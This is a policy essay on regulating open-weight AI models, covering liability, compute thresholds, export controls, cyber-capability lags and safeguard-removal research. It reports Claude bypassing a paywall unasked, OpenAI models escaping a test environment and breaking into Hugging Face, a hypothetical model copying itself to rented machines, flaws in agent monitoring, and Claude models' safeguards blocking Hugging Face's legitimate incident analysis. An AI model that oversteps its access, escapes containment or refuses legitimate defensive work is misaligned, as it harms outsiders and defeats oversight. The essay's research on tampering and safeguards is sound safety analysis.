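Anthropic confirmed in 2026 that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts from Georgia, according to Bot Mutiny. Claude was working on an internal statistics project, and nobody had asked it to do this. Anthropic says that Claude did not access any voter registration system or individual records.

Responsibility was fairly easy to assign, because one company had built the model, run it and set the task. With an open-weight model, five parties might share those roles: the original developer, someone who fine-tuned the model, a hosting company, a business that built an agent with it, and a customer who gave the agent a job. If the agent broke into a computer, each could truthfully deny ordering the break-in. Criminal laws against hacking often require that a person knew or intended that the access was unauthorised, and in this case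 perhaps nobody did.

A law could instead make the business that deploys an agent liable for the damage it does, much as employers in many countries are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The business would then have a reason to restrict what the agent can access and to keep logs. This might be unfair to a small firm that could not have discovered a fault in the model, so the law could let the firm recover its losses from whoever caused the fault. The firm could not do so if the fault came from an anonymous uploader. Firms might then prefer models with known developers, or buy insurance, and either would make some open-weight models less attractive for work that could harm outsiders.

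All this depends on somebody having deployed the agent. If a model copied itself to a rented machine, investigators might trace it to the person who ran the original and ask whether that person had been careless. If they could not trace it, they could reach only the company renting out the machine, which would not have known that its customer was an AI model. Requiring the company to suspend such an account when warned would be more useful than allowing claims against it for damages.

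Investigators would need reliable logs in either case, and even the leading developers don't always have them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. If the logs are in another country, investigators must also ask its government for help, and a host that deletes logs after a month may have done so before the request arrives. States could agree on a minimum period for keeping logs without first agreeing on who should be liable.

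### How fast a body would have to act

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

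Forecasts like these depend on whether each advance in AI speeds up the next. Forecasters often borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which software efficiency S improves at a rate of S^(1−β) × R. R is research effort, and β is how quickly new discoveries get harder. Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, R/S^β. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth that a given amount of research produces, so research effort has to double to keep growth steady. Progress accelerates if better AI more than doubles the effort, but slows if it raises the effort by only half, even though AI is helping more than before.

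Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the argument that the forecasts depend on most.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They differ mainly in expecting AI to affect society slowly, because people and organisations change slowly. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years, and somebody has to reform the trials before patients benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a similar case and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

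Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that test scores are good evidence of how well AI can do research, and see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is that expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They helped to run that study, so it doesn't independently support their position, but they plan to repeat it regularly with newer models. Acceptances from the original authors would be strong evidence against their position.

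If the AI Futures Project is right, an international body that took three years to negotiate would open after the most important decisions had been made. The few governments with leading developers would need to agree within months on how to respond if AI research became largely automated, and to cover models that companies use internally. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have longer and should spend much of that time reforming institutions and making society more resilient. In that case, a treaty rushed through to fit one forecast could needlessly concentrate power in a few laboratories and governments.

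Slow institutions are a much more convincing reason to expect gradual change in medicine or employment than in crime. A hospital needs trials, training and a budget before it changes how it treats patients, but a thief who downloads a model needs nobody's approval. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is why they emphasize resilience so heavily. Banks and power companies may have only as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The British estimate of that lag is four to seven months for cyber abilities.

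## Control over chips, training runs and exports

If banks and power companies have only a few months to prepare for what open-weight models can do, governments need to know early which abilities are coming. They have little hope of tracking copies of a model once its weights are public. DeepSeek published most of R1's weights at one byte each, so the files total roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on a hard drive that costs less than most phones. Training a leading model is easier to track because it takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, and somewhere to house and power them.

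### What a training run looks like from outside

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of Nvidia's. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over any of the three firms has a fair chance of learning where large numbers of chips have gone.

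The sites are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. If they average 40 per cent of that rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Counting servers and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need some 42 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 35,000 American homes. A power company has to plan for a customer of that size, and satellites can photograph the building.

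Without an inspection or the operator's records, an outside observer still could not tell whether the chips were being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos.

### Which models exceed the thresholds

Engineers usually estimate training compute as C = 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses for each token. When a token passes through the network, each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight, making six in all.

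Many recent models are divided into sections called experts, and only a few of these run for any given token. The weights that run are called "active". R1 has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for each token.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. On the assumptions above, 2,000 H100s could do the work in about three and a half months using 3 megawatts, a load that would attract little notice in a commercial data centre.

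| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (DeepSeek R1, pre-training) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 56 billion | 30 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just | No |
| 405 billion (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 560 billion | 30 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Just |

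R1 is a hard case for rules based on compute alone. It alarmed governments and investors around the world in early 2025, yet its pre-training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, used more than ten times as much.

The higher figure comes from the Biden administration. After the president's 2023 executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed that developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau estimated that only a small number of firms had such models, according to CEPA, a think tank. California later used the same threshold. The threshold was a sensible way to pick out a few leading companies without burdening everyone else, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point.

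### China's draft export catalogue

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. The report came a few weeks after the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Ministry had called in the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) discusses this alongside a speech President Xi gave in Shanghai ten days later. He told his audience to "encourage open-source", but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

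On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the controls would cover large-model technology if the model met any of three tests: training compute of 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments.

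Whether a company needed permission would then depend on how it supplied the technology. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Commerce Ministry's explanation.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through a programming interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology already published as open source or in academic papers | Outside the controls |
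| Releases restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, issued more or less on filing |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Exports technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |

In the top row, China would let foreigners use the model as long as the technology stayed in China. The American order in June took the opposite approach and treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. China's approach would not stop foreigners from distilling the model by training their own models on its outputs. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes model outputs as a consequential problem that debates about chips and weights have mostly ignored.

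The three tests compensate for some of one another's weaknesses. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would meet the parameter test whatever its training compute. The model in the worked example would also meet that test if its 40 billion active parameters were part of a total of 2 trillion. A small model distilled from a large one would meet neither numerical test but might still rank in the top ten. As new models overtake an old one in the rankings, it drops out of the controls without anybody amending the catalogue.

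The ranking test works poorly for openly released models because outsiders usually rank a model after its developer has published it, and by then the draft would treat it as public technology and exclude it. The ministries could avoid this by having models tested privately before release. They would also have to decide which rankings count. Reuters reported that the draft refers to assessments of performance, use or efficiency without naming them. A ranking by use would select popular models, which may not be dangerous.

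Observers disagree about the draft's purpose. The ministry told Xinhua that malicious-code technology could harm all of humanity if non-state actors obtained it, and that the aim is to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as an attempt to keep tools that Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the draft reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. The other items on the list partly support the commercial reading. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they include 12 solar technologies and designs for stacked AI chips, and quotes a professor who says the catalogue prevents foreigners from "cherry-picking"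 advanced Chinese technology.

The automatic licence is the most important provision for open release. Developers could keep publishing weights, as the ministry says it wants, but they would have to tell the government first. Officials could later make approval discretionary for the most capable models without building a new system. A commentary by Vivek Chilukuri, listed by CNAS, describes the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from open weights. That may be right in the long run, but the draft leaves current practice largely intact.

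The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. Until one takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. Registration gives the government information about the deal, the recipient and the intended use, but it is not a permit. EconoTimes reports that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers outside China. A month later, the United States made it harder for them to use such servers.

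### The American rule on rented chips

The United States already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China. A Chinese developer could get around this by renting chips that belonged to somebody else and never entered China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this.

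The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Subsidiaries are covered if their ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying them, it must get a licence then. Data centres that already have such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to American chips. Officials will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network, are exempt.

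The Bureau also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips through those countries. Companies with American parents are exempt if the required reports are made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that parts of the rule were unexpected and will have major consequences for many industries. The government threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chips.

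China's draft therefore applies to finished technology, based on how capable or large the model is, while the American rule applies before a model exists, based on who the customer is. The American rule restricts a Chinese company training a harmless weather model as much as one training a system that could attack banks. It doesn't limit what a French or American developer trains with the same chips, or whether anyone publishes the result. Moonshot expects that losing overseas computing would stretch the time between its major releases to a year or more, which suggests that the rule may work quite well as a control on a rival country. It would control dangerous open-weight models only indirectly, mainly by slowing some of the companies that publish them.

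The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have extended export controls to the weights of closed models but, according to Just Security, not to those of open ones.

### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Much of the debate about controlling open models focuses on the period after release, when developers have already lost that control.

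The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by Tech Policy Press, objects that once a model is published, an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The Just Security article on the Diffusion Rule adds that such a ban would disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. It suggests that governments instead assess each model's risks and choose a suitable way to release it.

Before a model's weights are published, a state can restrict the sale and rental of chips and the transfer of the weights. It can also require the developer to notify the government before release, as China's automatic licence would. After publication, a state can still restrict the supply of chips that companies need to run a large model for paying customers, but this does little about a model small enough to run on a laptop.

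Only the country that has the chips or the developer can apply these controls, and a country that tightens them alone may lose customers to an open model from elsewhere. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order in June, under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promoted it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Work on both releases must have begun before the order, but the timing helped Z.ai make its case to foreign customers.

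### How far open-weight models lag in cyber abilities

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It measures the capability lag, which is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

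The researchers tested narrow skills with 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what an unfamiliar one does. Someone with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience could do 18 of the tasks, eight required a specialist with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

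They also tested whether the models could carry out a complete attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the leaders in cyber abilities even at its release.

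AISI concludes that the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests, although DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task and the testers had to ask again.

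The open models were also cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated attack of 100 million tokens | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

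An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The low cost helps with simple attacks on many targets, where a few successes are enough, but it helps less with a long attack if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

The lag may have widened since, because the leading closed models had already jumped ahead. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and AISI warns in its report that the 4-to-7-month figure is not a prediction of when open models will match them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 had stalled.

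Broader measures also point to a modest gap, but they are harder to use. An article in *Transformer* put the best open-weight models about 15 per cent behind closed systems in performance. That figure covers far more than hacking, but a percentage difference in test results cannot show how many months a bank has to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year, which is a looser bound. None of these figures can replace a measurement of specific abilities, such as biological ones, for which the lag could be quite different.

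### A rule that takes twelve months to agree

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability on 1 January, and governments begin negotiating a rule about publishing models with that ability on the same day. They finish in twelve months, which would be fast for an international agreement. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, somebody publishes an open-weight model with the ability between May and August. When the rule takes effect the following January, people will have been able to download it for five to eight months. With the longer lag of 2025, the rule would still have been two to six months late.

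The rule could still be useful. By that January, open-weight models would match the closed models of the previous June to September, so they would still lack any abilities that appeared in closed models after September. A rule could arrive in time for those abilities, but only if it had been written to cover abilities that no model had when drafting began. A rule limited to the danger that prompted the negotiations would always be too late.

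Governments could also begin preparing before a closed model's public release, the point from which AISI measures the lag. Developers know what their models can do before release, and Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models. With three months' notice, a government would have 7 to 10 months to prepare instead of 4 to 7. Other countries would benefit only if that government passed the warning on.

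### How long compute will remain a control point

All of this assumes that the most capable models will keep coming from large, visible training runs. Just Security questions whether American policy can keep relying on such chokepoints. One reason for doubt, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), is that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs, which need no extra chips. The paper accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but the controls did not stop DeepSeek from building highly competitive models.

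Efficiency gains steadily make a fixed threshold less effective. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Soon after that, the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold as well. A regulator could lower the threshold at the same rate, but would then have to oversee more developers every year, including universities and small companies.

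Compute still matters as algorithms become more efficient, however, because the largest developers use the better algorithms too and can usually get further with more chips. A high compute threshold should therefore continue to identify most of the companies at the frontier. It will miss a smaller developer that reaches last year's frontier with a tenth of the compute, which distillation makes easier.

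Developers may also learn to hide large runs by dividing them among several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates after every step, so they need to be close together and have very fast connections. Researchers have developed methods in which separate groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps and then combine their results. For a model with 40 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a full update is 80 gigabytes. If ten sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, at ten seconds a step, each would need to send only about 130 megabits a second, which a good office connection can manage. The 30,000-chip run described earlier would become ten sites, each with 3,000 chips and using about 4 megawatts. Satellite photographs and electricity records would then be much less useful for detecting the run. But it would need about the same total number of chips or somewhat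 more, so controls on chip sales would still work, and a threshold would still apply if the developer had to report the whole run.

Compute used to run a model is harder to control under these rules than compute used to train it. Models often do better on difficult problems when they can write out more reasoning or make more attempts, and none of that counts toward training compute. At two operations per active parameter per token, the model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^18 FLOP for the 100 million tokens allowed in one of AISI's simulated attacks. Its training took 900,000 times as much. Washington's new rule covers chips used for running models as well as training them, but only when a data centre supplies a significant volume of computing power. A cloud company might notice a customer who started thousands of attacks at once, but a single attack would look like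 any other small job, and someone with suitable hardware could run it without a cloud company.

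## Deciding whether a model's weights may be published

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and chip and cloud controls do little about models that people run privately. A government that wants a say in publication therefore needs it before the developer uploads the weights. At present, developers mostly choose their own tests.

A careful decision would involve five steps:

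1. Test what the model can do in the most dangerous fields, such as biology and cyberattacks, with the tools a real user would have.
2. Ask experts to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous abilities, then repeat the tests.
3. Compare the results with what people can already do using other models, search engines and textbooks.
4. Choose a form of access, from full publication to none.
5. Record the tests, the reasons and the exact version of the model, so that someone else can check the decision.

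People can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters and account checks. Someone with modest skills and little money can usually remove its built-in safeguards too. Testers who examine only the version that the developer intends to publish will therefore learn little about the version a criminal would use.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed much of this procedure in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers deliberately made the model more dangerous. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They used OpenAI's own methods to train the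 larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and then to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not publish the resulting models.

The biology results show that testing only the original model can be misleading. The version intended for release scored zero on one set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it always refused, but after the extra training it scored above the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

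Training in cybersecurity made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, but its small improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The model often managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches, and more practice did not fix this. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

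OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the reasons for the release. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what open models could already do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already did about as well.

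This comparison probably overstated the added risk, because the researchers did not give rival models the same dangerous training. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because they had few examples of some important skills and ran the model with fairly simple software. Other people can keep improving that software for years after a release, even though the weights stay the same.

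Looking only at added risk can also let danger build up gradually. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open model scores 45, and the rule permits any release that adds no more than 3 points. Five releases could then reach 60 without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A fixed limit of 55 would block the fourth of these releases, which would score 57. But once somebody had published a model above the limit, enforcing it against everyone else would provide much less protection.

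In Transformer, the *Beyond the Binary* researchers object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a moving baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. They also note that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. Those versions alone don't show that OpenAI made a mistake, because it assumed in its tests that people would remove the safeguards. The lack of oversight is a stronger objection, because the company that wanted to publish the model also chose the tests, set the danger level and decided whether the model had reached it.

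### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards last. In tamper-resistant training, developers simulate attacks on the model while training it and adjust the weights so that the attacks fail. Circuit breaking disrupts the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. If the weights will be public, developers can apply either method only before release.

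Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran a common set of tests on such defences. They used nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. For each combination, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack.

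Without the condition about general ability, an attack could score well by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too incompetent to help. Even with the condition, the score mainly measures whether a model complies. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, and a model of that size may comply but still give useless instructions. A regulator would need separate tests of dangerous ability, like those OpenAI ran.

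A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Each group had used its own attacks and measures, and developers can easily overlook an attack that would defeat their own method. A developer's claim that its safeguards resist tampering should therefore carry little weight until outsiders have had time to try a range of attacks.

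### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals to get at it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons.

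The filter first searched documents for prohibited terms, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need another check. The strictest version of the filter removed the other 8 per cent. A less strict version, used in the last phase of training, passed them to a small AI classifier and kept those it classed as harmless, which roughly halved the number removed. This two-stage version used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

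The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, but the models still did poorly on questions about biological threats after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added later had withstood less than a tenth as much hostile training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering.

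Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. The attack took 17 hours on two advanced Nvidia chips, so a serious attacker would have the resources to continue. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and the dataset contained only fairly harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge. They do not know how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

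A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied each question with the abstract of the relevant scientific paper, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both hostile training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for such text doesn't need the model to find it. A model may still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining information from several, so testers should give it a search tool before deciding that it lacks an ability.

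The models were also small and not very good for their size. The multiple-choice test made knowledge difficult to measure, because a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers excluded questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question, but the improved test still measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. Filtering seems less effective against general tendencies, such as abusive language, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge.

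OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering may achieve little. Before training the model, the company filtered out some harmful material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The remaining biology data was evidently still enough for the model to learn a good deal. When a developer says it has filtered its data, regulators should ask what and how much it removed, and what the model can do after hostile training.

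Thorough filtering also takes knowledge away from people developing vaccines. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this but be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes GRAM, a cheaper method developed by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic. A GRAM model has a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. When it trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, but the core does so only part of the time. The knowledge therefore collects mainly in the module, which the developer can later delete.

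The researchers measured what each altered model still knew by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in the ordinary model's training. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the altered model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. In a trial on children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the special topics it was meant to keep and scored 0.61 on one the researchers had removed. A model trained without that topic scored 0.65. In another trial, on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, the researchers labelled only half of the training data. GRAM averaged 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for ordinary filtering, which had left unlabelled papers in the training data. Real filters also miss documents, so GRAM's ability to work with incomplete labels may be its most useful advantage.

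With GRAM, a developer could do one training run, then publish the core and keep the complete model for approved laboratories. Nobody knows yet whether this would work for a leading model. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens to test whether the knowledge would return, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of what the models could help someone do. They did not study whether later training in following instructions would weaken the separation.

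These methods look more promising for biology than for cyberattacks. Weapons-related virology appears in a fairly small and recognisable set of papers, while the skills needed to break into a computer overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair software. A developer could remove articles about hacking and still publish a model that was good at finding flaws in code, because good programmers need that skill too. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate closely entangled abilities.

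### Choosing a form of access

If a model fails its tests, the developer can still give some people access without publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered scheme in which openness depends on demonstrated safety.

| Form of access | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may download the weights | Most models, after assessment | The developer cannot reverse it |
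| Verified researchers may download the weights | The model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value | One leak has the same effect as publication |
| Researchers use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights | The research does not require the weights themselves | The host can restrict or observe the research |
| Outsiders have no access | The other forms are too dangerous | Outsiders cannot use or check the model |

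The second tier is modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive records under security rules. But a model is harder to contain. If 200 laboratories held the weights and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87 per cent. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Letting verified researchers download the weights may delay wider release or suit models that are only moderately dangerous. For more dangerous models, the controlled environment is safer because the weights stay in one place.

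The scheme leaves the thresholds between tiers to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long to write. That is reasonable, but someone still has to make the hardest judgement. A threshold set at "some help to a novice" would cover many useful models, while one set at "expert-level help" might come too late.

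A model's tier could also change over time. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a bargain with the leading American developers. Congress would give them the antitrust protection they have requested for cooperating on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could plan around regular releases, but a fixed date would pressure evaluators to approve a model. The evaluators would need the power to postpone a release without ending the bargain.

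### The dispute of July 2026

Most participants in the recent American debate accept that some models may be too dangerous to publish. They disagree about how to find out whether a particular model is, and what to assume until then.

The argument became much more public after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that approached the performance of the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3's debut prompted the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July.

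In the version Microsoft published, its signatories defend openness on several grounds besides distillation. They say open weights let a hospital or small company adapt a model without paying the highest prices for every task or depending on one supplier. More people can also examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards. They accept that open weights bring "real and distinct risks", including the loss of control after release, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

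Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from July, when two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like launching one. It then used a compressed version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened.

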